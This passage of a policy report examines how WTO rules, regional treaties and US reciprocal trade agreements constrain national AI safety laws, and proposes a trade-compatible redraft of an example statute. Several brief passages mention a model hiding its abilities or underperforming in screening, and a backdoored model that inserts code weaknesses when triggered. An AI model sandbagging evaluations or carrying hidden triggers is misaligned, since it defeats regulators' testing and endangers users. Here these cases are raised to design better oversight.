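In 2020 the EU, China, Canada and other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants agree to send appeals in their disputes with each other to arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. By mid-2025 nearly 60 WTO members had joined, counting each EU country separately. They included Japan, Brazil, Australia, Mexico, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Kingdom. The United States, South Korea, India, Indonesia and Taiwan had not joined.

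On that membership, a dispute about an AI law could end in these ways.

| Complainant | Whose AI law | Could the loser block the ruling by appealing? |
|---|---|---|
| China | EU, UK or Canada | No |
| EU | China | No |
| China or the EU | South Korea | Yes, unless both sides agree to arbitration |
| United States | EU, China or South Korea | Yes, unless both sides agree to arbitration |
| Any member | United States | Yes, unless both sides agree to arbitration |

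The arrangement has already produced a binding ruling in a technology dispute between the EU and China. In July 2025, arbitrators ruled against China's policy of having its courts bar patent holders from suing in other countries, and gave China 90 days to comply.

Chinese developers are the most likely targets of a country exclusion, and China has a better chance of getting a binding WTO ruling for them than the United States has for OpenAI or Anthropic. But a losing government doesn't always block a ruling by appealing into the void. The EU, for example, accepted the palm oil rulings. Since 2021, an EU law has let the European Commission retaliate without WTO permission if an opponent appeals into the void and refuses arbitration.

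Governments can also bring complaints under regional treaties, where the losing government usually cannot block a ruling by appealing it. In December 2024 a USMCA panel upheld an American complaint about Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn in food, because Mexico had not based them on an adequate risk assessment. Mexico withdrew the restrictions in February 2025. The United States could bring a similar case against a Canadian AI law, though it would have to rely on the treaty's digital or services chapters.

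### What partners promise in the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade

The United States also pressures other governments without going to a tribunal. According to CCIA, by August 2026 it had concluded ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. An eleventh, with Thailand, may follow. The American president and the Thai prime minister confirmed an agreement in November in the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement Between the United States of America* (2026), but the two countries had not yet signed or implemented it, according to International Business Times' *Trump Announces Thailand Tariff Pledge. $2.6 Billion In Farm Deals* (2026).

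Besides the ban on discrimination against American digital products, eight of the ten agreements have a clause on services. In most of the eight, the partner may not introduce new barriers that treat American service suppliers worse than domestic or other foreign ones. Unlike under GATS, this duty generally applies whether or not the country has opened the sector. A partner that never opened data processing could therefore still owe American AI developers equal treatment. Bangladesh, however, keeps an exemption for measures on which it has made no commitment in any of its trade agreements.

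Ecuador promised more, agreeing not to impose "new barriers that restrict U.S. services suppliers". The clause doesn't mention discrimination, so a strict licence for powerful models could breach it even if the licence applied equally to every developer. Malaysia's clause gives the United States any services commitment that Malaysia makes to another country outside the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

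The agreements don't define discrimination. Malaysia's agreement (text in the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia*) bars taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact", but its article on digital services leaves those words out. Malaysia could argue that the digital services article covers only rules that openly single out American companies. The United States would reply that "discriminate" also covers rules that disadvantage them in practice, as it does in WTO law. No tribunal exists to decide which reading is correct.

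Malaysia is the only partner whose digital clause has a footnote confirming its "right to regulate in the public interest". *The New Containment Doctrine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds it unclear whether these words give Malaysia real freedom or only political cover. It also suggests that American negotiators tightened later agreements by leaving them out. But the footnote opens with "for greater certainty", which treaty drafters use to confirm what is already true. The other nine partners can therefore argue that they have the same right without the footnote.

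### American standards and tests

Most of the agreements also limit how a partner may test American goods. Malaysia, for example, must let in goods that comply with "applicable" American or international standards, American technical regulations, or American or international testing procedures, "without additional conformity assessment requirements". It must also remove "duplicative or unnecessary testing". These duties are stricter than those in the TBT Agreement, which lets the importing government decide whether a foreign test gives equivalent assurance.

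Suppose an American company exports a server to Malaysia with a powerful model installed. The server meets American electrical standards, but American law sets no limit on how much the model may help someone make a biological weapon. The exporter could argue that the server complies with every applicable standard, so Malaysia may not test it again. Malaysia could answer that electrical tests deal with a different danger, and that testing whether the model helps someone make a biological weapon isn't "additional" if nobody has tested for that before. Malaysia's answer makes better sense of the clause, because otherwise the absence of American rules on a danger would prevent Malaysia from testing for it.

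The exporter would have a better argument if American law left testing to developers. Malaysia must "facilitate the acceptance" of American compliance procedures for goods that need no outside assessment in the United States. This wording doesn't clearly require Malaysia to accept a developer's own results, but it would make a requirement for independent testing harder to defend.

The duty varies between partners. Ecuador only has to accept American standards that are in line with international ones. Bangladesh can insist on certification by a government or internationally accredited laboratory. Guatemala's standards article requires only that tests not discriminate or act as hidden trade barriers, and that Guatemala remove unnecessary ones. Indonesia also agreed to let accredited American bodies test and certify information technology goods. CCIA expects these provisions to help "AI-enabled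 hardware" and connected devices cross borders more easily. The provisions cover only goods, so they don't restrict tests of models that customers use through foreign servers.

A separate duty on import licensing could affect the example statute's second requirement. Malaysia and Indonesia, among others, must not use import licences to restrict American goods, and any licence that isn't automatic must not make American exports less competitive. If customs officers had to see an AI licence before releasing a server, almost any delay would give the exporter grounds to complain. The government would be safer if it required the licence when a company offers the model for use.

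### A duty to copy American restrictions

For the fourth requirement, the agreements push in the opposite direction. If the United States restricts a good or service from a third country to protect its economic or national security and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree to a timetable. The corresponding article in the Indonesia agreement is a little looser because it applies to a concern that both countries have identified.

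If the United States banned imports of Chinese AI models, it could ask Malaysia to ban them too. A Malaysian ban would breach most-favoured-nation treatment under the WTO agreements unless the security exception applied, and Malaysia would struggle to prove that its own relations with China had reached a state of emergency. China and Malaysia both participate in the interim appeal arrangement, so China could obtain a ruling that Malaysia couldn't block.

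Malaysia must also consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If Malaysia signs a preferential trade agreement that jeopardizes those interests, the United States may terminate its own deal with Malaysia and restore its earlier tariffs. These clauses could discourage Malaysia from joining an AI agreement with China, though they probably don't cover an understanding between two testing institutes.

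### Enforcement without a judge

The agreements have no panels. If one side believes the other has broken a promise, it can take action under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". The Bangladeshi agreement sets the penalty as a return to the tariff rates of April 2025. The others don't specify a response, and most confirm that both sides keep the right to impose tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade or national security.

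Both governments can usually act this way on paper, but a small exporting country depends on the American market much more than the United States depends on that country. A tariff also needn't match the harm. Suppose a country exports $20 billion of goods a year to the United States, and its AI law costs American developers $60 million in sales. WTO retaliation could block about $60 million of trade. If the United States instead raised its tariff on all the country's goods from 10 to 12.5 percent, importers would pay another $500 million a year on the same volume of goods.

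Either side can leave the US agreement with Malaysia on 180 days' notice and the one with Indonesia on 30 days' notice. A partner that wants to adopt a strict AI law could therefore get out of its promises quickly, but it would then face whatever tariffs the United States chose.

### The Supreme Court ruling on emergency tariffs

The threat behind the first agreements was the "reciprocal" tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* reports that the agreed tariff rates had all started from those tariffs. The United States had signed eight of the ten agreements by 19 February 2026, according to the dates in USTR's *Presidential Tariff Actions*. The next day the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law doesn't authorise tariffs, and on 24 February Customs stopped collecting those imposed under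 it.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country had expected to pay a 19 percent tariff under its agreement but now paid only a temporary global tariff of 10 percent, according to The Star's *ART deal not applicable after US Supreme Court overturns tariffs, says Johari* (2026). He declared the deal no longer applicable. But neither government had given written notice of termination, so the deal's legal status was unclear, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026).

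The administration soon rebuilt its leverage. It based the temporary tariff on Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows surcharges of up to 15 percent for 150 days. A trade court struck down that tariff for some plaintiffs, according to DFDL's *US Indonesia Trade Deal*. In July the United States announced new tariffs on 60 trading partners, including China, India and the EU (CNA's *US unveils new tariffs on 60 partners as Trump rebuilds trade agenda* (2026)). The administration justified them by citing investigations into forced labour. Jordan signed its agreement that month and secured a 10 percent rate, while some countries faced 12.5 percent, according to International Trade Insights' *Reciprocal Trade Agreement*.

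By late November, facing proposed new American tariffs, Malaysia's minister was relying on the deal again. He argued that Malaysia should keep the benefit of having signed early, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). His reversal suggests that the agreements matter to partners mainly as protection against worse tariffs, whatever their legal status.

That status is weak. After the Supreme Court's ruling, CSIS found that none of the six signed agreements it examined had entered into force, because the partners hadn't finished their domestic procedures. Malaysia never ratified its agreement, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. Indonesia's was still unratified when DFDL reviewed it. USTR's list records signing dates, so it doesn't show whether any of the other agreements has since taken effect.

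### Section 301 and the annual list of trade barriers

The forced labour tariffs rest on Section 301 of the same Trade Act, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign policies and impose tariffs in response. A policy qualifies if it is "unreasonable" and burdens American commerce, even if it breaches no trade agreement. The example country could therefore face American tariffs over its AI law even if it won every argument at the WTO.

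The affected country could bring its own WTO case, but the Appellate Body has no members, so the losing side can block a panel ruling by appealing it. In 2020 a panel found that earlier Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods breached WTO rules. The United States appealed and kept the tariffs.

Investigations often begin with complaints that American officials have already published. Each year USTR issues the National Trade Estimate, a list of foreign trade barriers. The list has no legal force, but other governments can see from it what American negotiators are likely to raise. The 2025 edition included two EU laws on online platforms, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.

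In November 2026, USTR (2026) determined that 14 economies had policies causing excess manufacturing capacity, and proposed action against them. The investigations did not concern AI rules. In *Notes from Washington (and other trade-related irritations)*, Lowe (2026) expects more tariffs and threats during the rest of Trump's term, and describes the EU as one of Trump's favourite targets, particularly when it discusses taxing American technology companies.

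### Platform rules, digital taxes and AI rules

Most of the documented pressure on digital policy concerns platforms and taxes. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, bans the largest platforms from favouring their own products in search results. CSIS argues that the United States could not persuade the EU to repeal such rules, so it now uses trade deals to stop other countries from copying them. CSIS calls this strategy "containment".

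The main texts of the Malaysian and Indonesian agreements don't mention AI. Their terms on digital services are broad enough to cover an AI law, but CSIS thinks American negotiators were aiming at platform regulation. Cambodia is the only partner that promised not to adopt a digital competition regime that "unreasonably or unjustifiably restricts U.S. commerce", and that promise wouldn't cover a safety test.

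In their non-binding joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. The statement includes specific promises about European environmental rules but does not mention the AI Act. The European Commission said that the EU's two platform laws were not part of the negotiations. South Korea also has a non-binding understanding with the United States, in which it commits to ensuring that American companies don't face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital services. That text mentions platform rules but not AI.

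American officials have opposed AI rules more directly outside these documents. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That April, Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the EU had written to the European Commission to object to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. In December 2025, USTR threatened restrictions on European service companies in a dispute over EU digital rules and taxes, and named the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets.

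American critics complain that many digital laws look neutral but apply mainly to American companies. The House Judiciary Committee made this point to Brazil's finance ministry about a bill on "platforms with systemic relevance". CCIA adds that governments often regulate large platforms without clear evidence that consumers have suffered, and that the rules can serve as industrial policy.

This complaint is weaker for AI safety rules. A platform law often defines its targets by revenue or number of users, and size alone doesn't show that a company has behaved badly. A computing threshold is a rough measure of what a model can do, and dangers tend to grow with a model's abilities. The EU's threshold also applies to Chinese developers.

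Critics object that no independent body decides whether a rule discriminates. CSIS warns that the agreements' vague wording gives the United States wide latitude to say what counts as a breach. Many Malaysians also criticised their agreement as rushed, one-sided and a threat to national sovereignty. The lack of an independent decision-maker is the more serious problem for AI, because a government with an even-handed safety law can't prove the law is fair to a tribunal if the agreement doesn't provide one.

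CSIS expects the strategy to work mainly on small economies. The EU kept both of its platform laws. Brazil kept its platform bill despite a Section 301 investigation into its digital trade and payment policies, but this is only partial evidence of resistance because the bill has not passed. Pressure on taxes has worked on a larger economy. In June 2025 Trump ended trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

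### Whether any AI safety rule has given way

No AI safety rule is known to have been repealed after an explicit tariff threat, as Canada's tax was. The closest case is in the United Kingdom. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed a bill on powerful AI models, partly to align with the Trump administration. The bill would have made companies submit large models to the government's AI institute for testing, a requirement much like the first one in the example statute.

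The report is good evidence that American views affected the timing of an AI safety law, but poor evidence that trade obligations did. Ministers also wanted Britain to remain attractive to AI companies, and a dispute over copyright later complicated their plans. The UK might therefore have delayed the bill even if the United States had never threatened tariffs.

The EU's postponement of its rules on high-risk AI is harder to interpret. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that EU officials had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. But European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a pause, and standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply.

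American pressure doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the postponement. The duties on general-purpose models fall mostly on American developers, and the American mission had objected to the code that explains them, but the EU didn't postpone them. They began on time in August 2025, and the AI Office gained its power to enforce them a year later. The rules that the EU did postpone cover many European companies that use AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices.

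South Korea's decision to hold back most fines for at least a year could also be a concession to the United States. But Korean companies had asked for more time too, and the leniency applies to them as well as to foreign developers.

Pressure could also weaken enforcement without changing any law. A regulator might ask fewer questions, accept weaker answers or settle for a smaller fine because its government fears new tariffs. The AI Office has so far sent questions and imposed no fines, but its enforcement powers are only four months old, and an ordinary investigation could easily take longer than that.

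Researchers call this effect "regulatory chill". It is hard to prove because governments rarely announce that they dropped a rule out of fear, so internal documents are usually the only direct evidence. The European Commission's 2021 note on source code shows trade officials narrowing a draft AI law before any country had complained. Comparable records from the 2025 and 2026 tariff negotiations would show whether governments gave up anything more important.

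## How to write a safety regime that survives a trade challenge

A legislature could remove most of the example statute's legal weaknesses without giving up its aims. The table shows redrafted versions of the four requirements and of the threshold that determines which models they cover.

| Original text | Main legal weakness | Safer text | Safety lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** models trained above a set amount of computing power | The threshold sits just above the only domestic model | The institute screens every model above a low threshold, and full duties apply to any model that scores above a published level | A model that hides its abilities may escape the full evaluation |
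| **Evaluation:** the institute tests each model before release, with access to the weights | Stricter than necessary if less access would do; may breach source code clauses | The institute starts with an interface, moves to the developer's servers if results are unclear, and takes a copy only for written reasons | Some tests take longer, and the developer may learn what they involve |
| **Licence:** nobody may offer a model without one | The regulator could use it to limit the number of suppliers | The regulator must license every applicant that meets published limits, give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal | The regulator can't refuse a model over a danger it hasn't defined, except by emergency order |
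| **Weight security:** a fixed standard everywhere, with inspectors | Other states may refuse inspectors; the rule shuts out all open-weight models | Developers must keep out a stated kind of attacker, approved reviewers may check, and published weights are exempt | Reviewers may be less strict than officials |
| **Country exclusion:** no models from listed countries | Discriminates openly by origin | The regulator may ban a particular model after finding a specific danger, and the developer can contest the finding | Testers may miss sabotage that a ban by origin would keep out |

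The redraft loses the most protection by replacing the country exclusion, because a hostile government could order a developer to hide a trigger that testers never find. A separate emergency law could restore some of that protection by letting the government exclude a country's models during a war or a comparable crisis. The law would require the government to explain how an enemy might use the models, and it would expire when the crisis ended. The government would then rely on the security exception only where it had a good chance of winning.

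The institute should test open-weight models with their safeguards removed, because any user can do the same.

### Measuring abilities instead of computing power

Under the redraft, computing power determines only which models get a short screening test. Suppose all fifteen models on the market, including the domestic one, exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Screening takes two working days per model and a full evaluation takes 30. If eight models score above the published level, the institute needs 270 working days, instead of the 450 it would need to fully evaluate all fifteen. It could also fully evaluate one or two randomly chosen low scorers, which would give developers less reason to train a model to do badly in the screening.

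The statute should say in advance how the regulator will handle scores near the limit. If a model solves 42 percent of 200 tasks and the limit is 40 percent, chance alone could move the score by about 7 points either way. The statute could, for example, require a second test with 2,000 tasks, which would cut the margin of error to about 2 points. A regulator that decided close cases one by one would soon have to justify decisions that favored domestic developers.

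The statute should also make the regulator review the threshold and the limit every year. Article 2.3 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* forbids governments to keep a technical regulation if the reasons for it no longer exist, or if a less trade-restrictive rule could deal with changed circumstances. The EU lost part of the palm oil dispute because it reviewed its data late.

### A written risk assessment and performance goals

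No WTO agreement requires a formal risk assessment for AI, but the government will need one as evidence. Under Article 2.5 of the TBT Agreement, another member can ask the government to justify a technical regulation that may significantly affect trade. The regulator should finish the assessment before the legislature votes, because a panel may doubt reasons that first appear after a complaint.

The assessment should describe the danger, state how much risk the country accepts, and compare the alternatives. Suppose the institute prepares ten models with known dangerous abilities and asks different evaluators to find them. Developers find them in five models, private auditors in eight, and the institute in nine. These results would help the government reject self-assessment but give it little reason to reject private auditors, since a difference of one model in ten could easily be luck. The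 regulator should then either run a larger trial or let approved auditors do some of the testing.

Performance goals leave developers free to choose their methods. The redraft limits how much help a model may give with a biological weapon, without prescribing a particular filter. Such goals are harder to check than a list of required equipment, and a small developer may not know how to meet them. The regulator can publish methods that it will accept as sufficient, while letting developers prove that something else works just as well. The EU's code of practice takes a similar approach to securing model weights.

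### Notice, comments and emergencies

The TBT Agreement's duty to notify drafts covers both the rules and the testing procedures. The government must supply the text on request and take written comments into account. The TBT Committee recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments.

Suppose the government publishes its draft on 1 February, takes comments until early April, and adopts the final text on 1 June. With the usual six-month interval, the rules take effect on 1 December, ten months after the draft. GATS has no equivalent duty to give advance notice, but a single timetable is simpler if the statute covers both installed and hosted models.

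The agreement's urgency route also covers problems that "threaten to arise", so a government needn't wait for an attack. It must still consider other members' comments after adopting the measure. The statute could let the regulator issue a 90-day emergency order, renewable only after the regulator publishes its evidence and answers those comments. The time limit would make it harder for a complainant to argue that the government had used an emergency to avoid scrutiny.

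### Decisions that a developer can contest

The regulator should decide each application within a published period, such as 45 working days. A refusal should name the limit the model exceeded and explain what would have to change. Russia lost on most of its railway instructions because it did not give that kind of detail.

Article 5.2.8 of the TBT Agreement requires a procedure for reviewing complaints about testing, and GATS requires governments to provide prompt review of administrative decisions that affect service suppliers. The body that hears appeals should be independent of the institute and able to order a new test. It may have to examine pathogen questions that are kept secret from the developer, in which case an expert with a security clearance could check them on the developer's behalf and report whether the test was fair.

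The same procedure works for the model-level bans that replace the country list. Suppose testers find that a model inserts weaknesses into code whenever a prompt mentions a certain ministry. The regulator suspends the model at once, gives the developer the evidence, and holds a hearing within two weeks. The developer might show that the fault came from poisoned training data and release a corrected version. The original text gives a developer from a listed country no such remedy.

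Evaluators need protection as well as powers. The statute should give them the right to run tests without the developer recording the questions, and make it an offence to punish an employee who helps them. In return, the institute should keep its own secure log, delete any copy of the weights after the appeal period, and bar its testers from joining a competing developer for a year.

### How to accept foreign evaluations

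The redraft should let a developer submit a foreign evaluation and require the regulator to state in writing which parts it accepts. The government could also negotiate mutual recognition agreements under Article 6.3 of the TBT Agreement, or let accredited foreign evaluators take part in its assessment procedures under Article 6.4.

Under Article 2.7, a government must give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's technical regulation as equivalent if that regulation fulfils the same objectives as its own. For example, a Korean rule might limit AI models' help with biological weapons to the same degree but in different words. The government must consider the foreign rule seriously but need not accept it.

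For hosted models, GATS Article VII lets a government that is deciding on a licence recognise requirements the supplier has met in another country, either by agreement or on its own initiative. If it recognises British evaluations, it must give other members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar arrangement or show that their own evaluations deserve recognition. It must also notify the WTO. An agreement between allies is therefore lawful only if other members can also qualify.

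Article 39 of the EU AI Act, which provides for foreign assessors, follows a similar idea, and Recital 127 links it to the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement. These provisions concern high-risk systems and don't require the AI Office to accept foreign tests of general-purpose models.

### What mutual recognition takes

The agreement between the US and the EU on drug factory inspections shows how much work recognition needs. Both sides had similar rules on good manufacturing practice, yet they often inspected the same factories. In 1998 they agreed to rely on each other's inspections, but the arrangement never fully worked, and they rewrote it in 2017. By then, American officials had spent about three years observing how the EU audited its national inspectorates. They assessed each country separately, accepting the first eight by November 2017 and the last in July 2019. The American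 regulator also had to agree to share full inspection reports, including trade secrets. Each side kept the right to inspect a factory itself.

AI institutes don't yet have the common rules that the drug inspectors started with. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links institutes from nine countries and the EU, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guide to best practice, completed in July. The guide covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities, and keep records. These are measurement methods, so two institutes could follow all of them and still disagree about which results show that a model is too dangerous.

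The network has also run three joint testing exercises, the latest on AI agents. AISI's list of nine participants in the latest exercise doesn't include the United States. In February, NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, called the members' agreement on automated evaluations a "preliminary consensus" and said its institute would continue to advocate for American interests.

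Evaluators may also lose access to models. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the British institute, and then withdrawn the request. A country that relied entirely on British evaluations could have lost its evidence about new American models because of a decision in Washington. Countries should therefore keep enough staff to test models themselves.

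Governments have at least promised to do more. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to a common evaluation framework and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Britain, France, Japan, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, China and Google did not. Britain and Canada announced a plan in October that comes closer to recognition. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices, and explore coordinated evaluations.

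Developers have reasons to support this work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that they won't want to give each institute a different form of access or repeat tests that produce the same evidence. It adds that a practice the institutes agreed on and put into national rules would be a standard. But the network would probably have to open its standard-setting to all WTO members for the practice to count as an international standard in trade law.

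Two institutes could begin by testing the same ten models separately and comparing their results. If they agreed on nine, they could find out why they disagreed on the tenth and then recognise each other's results in biology, leaving cyberattacks for later. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) similarly draws on nanotechnology, telecommunications and other fields to recommend agreeing early on definitions and measurements and building trust through verification. Even so, the drug agreement suggests that full recognition will take years.

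### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a much more ambitious system, in which an International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. One version of the standards would require licences for large data centres and for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

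The plan borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum standards and audits governments. China recognises foreign flight crew licences that meet those standards, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if its regulator does not meet them. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. Their evidence from financial regulation is more relevant. The share of countries complying with international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. International pressure can evidently change national laws, though the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

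*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) objects that AI governance "cannot simply replicate" institutions such as those for aviation and shipping. The difference also matters in trade law, because a badly maintained plane endangers the country where it lands, whereas a shirt is no more dangerous if its manufacturer used an uncertified chatbot to plan deliveries.

Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that the import bans are compatible with WTO law at first sight. They cite the exceptions for health and security, and expect bans that follow international standards to pass the necessity test if they reduce the risks. That is too optimistic for the ban they describe. It treats goods differently according to the country where the AI behind them was developed, so it would probably breach most-favoured-nation treatment. It would probably also fall outside the TBT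 Agreement, because uncertified AI in a supply chain needn't affect the product. Its presumption in favour of rules based on international standards would then not apply.

The government would have to rely on the health exception. Excluding a dangerous model might well be necessary to protect life, but it is much harder to justify excluding every shirt and chair made with its help. The complainant would propose banning only the model instead. Supporters of the broader ban could answer that nothing less puts enough pressure on uncertified countries to regulate developers, whose models might cause harm anywhere. The shrimp dispute supports using market access to influence other countries' policies, but that case fell under the conservation exception, which doesn't require a measure to be "necessary".

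Certification by country also has the main fault of the example statute's list, because a safe model from an uncertified country can't be imported. The security exception wouldn't solve this unless there were an emergency in international relations. A binding UN Security Council decision would solve it, but either the United States or China could veto it.

The condition for joining creates a further problem. Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, makes a commitment to the import ban one of the standards for certification, though the full report presents this as an option. A country that tests its own models very well but continues to trade with uncertified neighbours would lose its certificate for a reason that has little to do with the safety of its models. Members would have a better argument if they only required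 it to stop re-exporting uncertified models.

Several changes would strengthen the proposal:

- Members would ban only dangerous models and products that contain them, not everything made with their help.
- A developer in an uncertified country could apply for its own certificate, as shrimp importers could under the revised American rules. The proposal already lets the new organisation monitor firms for governments that want help, so it would have suitable staff.
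- Any country could join on the same terms, with technical help and a right to challenge a refusal.
- Members would ask the WTO for a waiver before the bans began.

In 2003, WTO members granted a waiver for the Kimberley Process, under which participating countries trade rough diamonds only with each other to keep out stones that finance rebel armies. They later extended the waiver. A waiver formally needs a three-quarters majority, though members normally decide by consensus. A waiver for AI safety rules would be much harder to obtain, because a ban on uncertified AI could exclude a major power's most valuable companies, whereas no large economy depended on selling conflict diamonds.

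### An exception for AI oversight

Governments could also change the treaties. A new trade agreement might contain a clause like this: "Nothing in this agreement prevents a party from evaluating an AI model, before or after it enters the market, or from obtaining the access that the evaluation needs, if the party applies the same conditions to domestic models and protects confidential information." This clause would settle most arguments between the parties about source code and weights, but it wouldn't excuse a breach of the WTO agreements.

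*Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) cites a WTO estimate that 2 percent of regional trade and digital economy agreements have an explicit provision on AI. *AI-Related Disciplines* (Li and Tanita, 2024) examines five that do. Their AI provisions are 150 to 350 words long, don't define AI, and mainly encourage cooperation. A government accused of breaching a source code clause could cite such a provision as evidence that both sides valued AI safety, but it couldn't use it as a defence.

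Kushe and Mugdha want stronger terms, with a standing committee that could interpret the treaty, update its technical annexes and conduct joint audits. The committee would be useful because negotiators can't predict which kinds of access evaluators will need in five years. Kushe and Mugdha also want the treaty to confirm that source code clauses don't stop governments from requiring information about an AI system's security architecture, resilience or energy use. To cover the example statute, that list should also include tests of dangerous abilities and, where necessary, access to weights.

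A narrower source code clause would be the easiest change, because two governments can agree on it without anyone else. It should define source code as instructions a person can read, state that using a model through an interface isn't access to its code, and let regulators appoint a technical institute. It should also drop the word "specific" from the exception for inspections, as the UK and Ukraine did.

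Changing the WTO agreements would take much longer. Members agreed on an amendment about patented medicines in December 2005, and it didn't take effect until January 2017. An understanding in the TBT Committee would be more realistic. In 2024 the committee adopted voluntary guidelines on choosing testing procedures for products in general, and it could write a version for AI that explains when interface testing is enough and what counts as an equivalent foreign evaluation. Voluntary guidance can still matter in a dispute, since the Appellate Body used the committee's principles on standard-setting to interpret the TBT Agreement. But the committee has no authority over hosted models, so the services council would need to adopt a parallel text.

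Even guidance could be difficult to negotiate. Ciuriak and Rodionova (2020), in *Trading AI*, expect multilateral rules on AI to be harder to agree on than the WTO's rules on food safety, because AI affects a much broader range of interests. WTO members also disagree about who should judge a security claim. Talks limited to testing methods would be more likely to succeed than talks about which models governments may ban.

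### Whether compatibility weakens safety rules

Campaigners who distrust trade agreements can fairly object that all this drafting can delay and weaken regulation. The ordinary timetable takes ten months in the example above, and developers could release several models in that time. Lawyers may tell a regulator to gather more evidence when its scientists already think the danger is clear. Officials may also drop a useful power because another government might complain. The European Commission's trade department, for example, tried to narrow access to source code before anyone had complained. A small institute that has to answer comments from foreign ministries also has less time to test models.

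Some of the changes would improve safety anyway. Measuring abilities catches a dangerous model that needed little computing power, and testing the domestic model closes the most obvious gap in the original statute. The delay is a more serious drawback. A legislature can reduce it by writing the emergency procedure into the statute, so that officials don't have to invent one during a crisis. It should also be willing to risk losing on a point that matters. An adverse WTO ruling leads to a recommendation and time to comply, which may be acceptable if the requirement prevents a catastrophe.

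Exporters worry about the opposite mistake, a treaty that excuses any measure a government calls AI safety. A domestic developer could then ask for protection from competitors by describing them as unsafe. Governments could also use the exception to protect jobs. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* urges the WTO to permit "calibrated flexibility" for policies that protect employment from AI, and lists import restrictions among likely government responses. Protecting workers may be a good aim, but an exception broad enough to cover both safety and employment would make it hard to tell a safety rule from help for a local industry. Small developers would suffer most, since they can least afford to meet different rules in every country.

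An exception could relax the rules on evidence but keep those on discrimination. Governments could model it on the WTO's food safety agreement, which allows provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient but requires a government to seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. For AI, they could set a time limit of perhaps two years and allow such measures only if they apply equally to domestic and foreign models. A regulator could then act on an early warning, while a domestic developer would gain little by lobbying for a restriction it would also have to obey.
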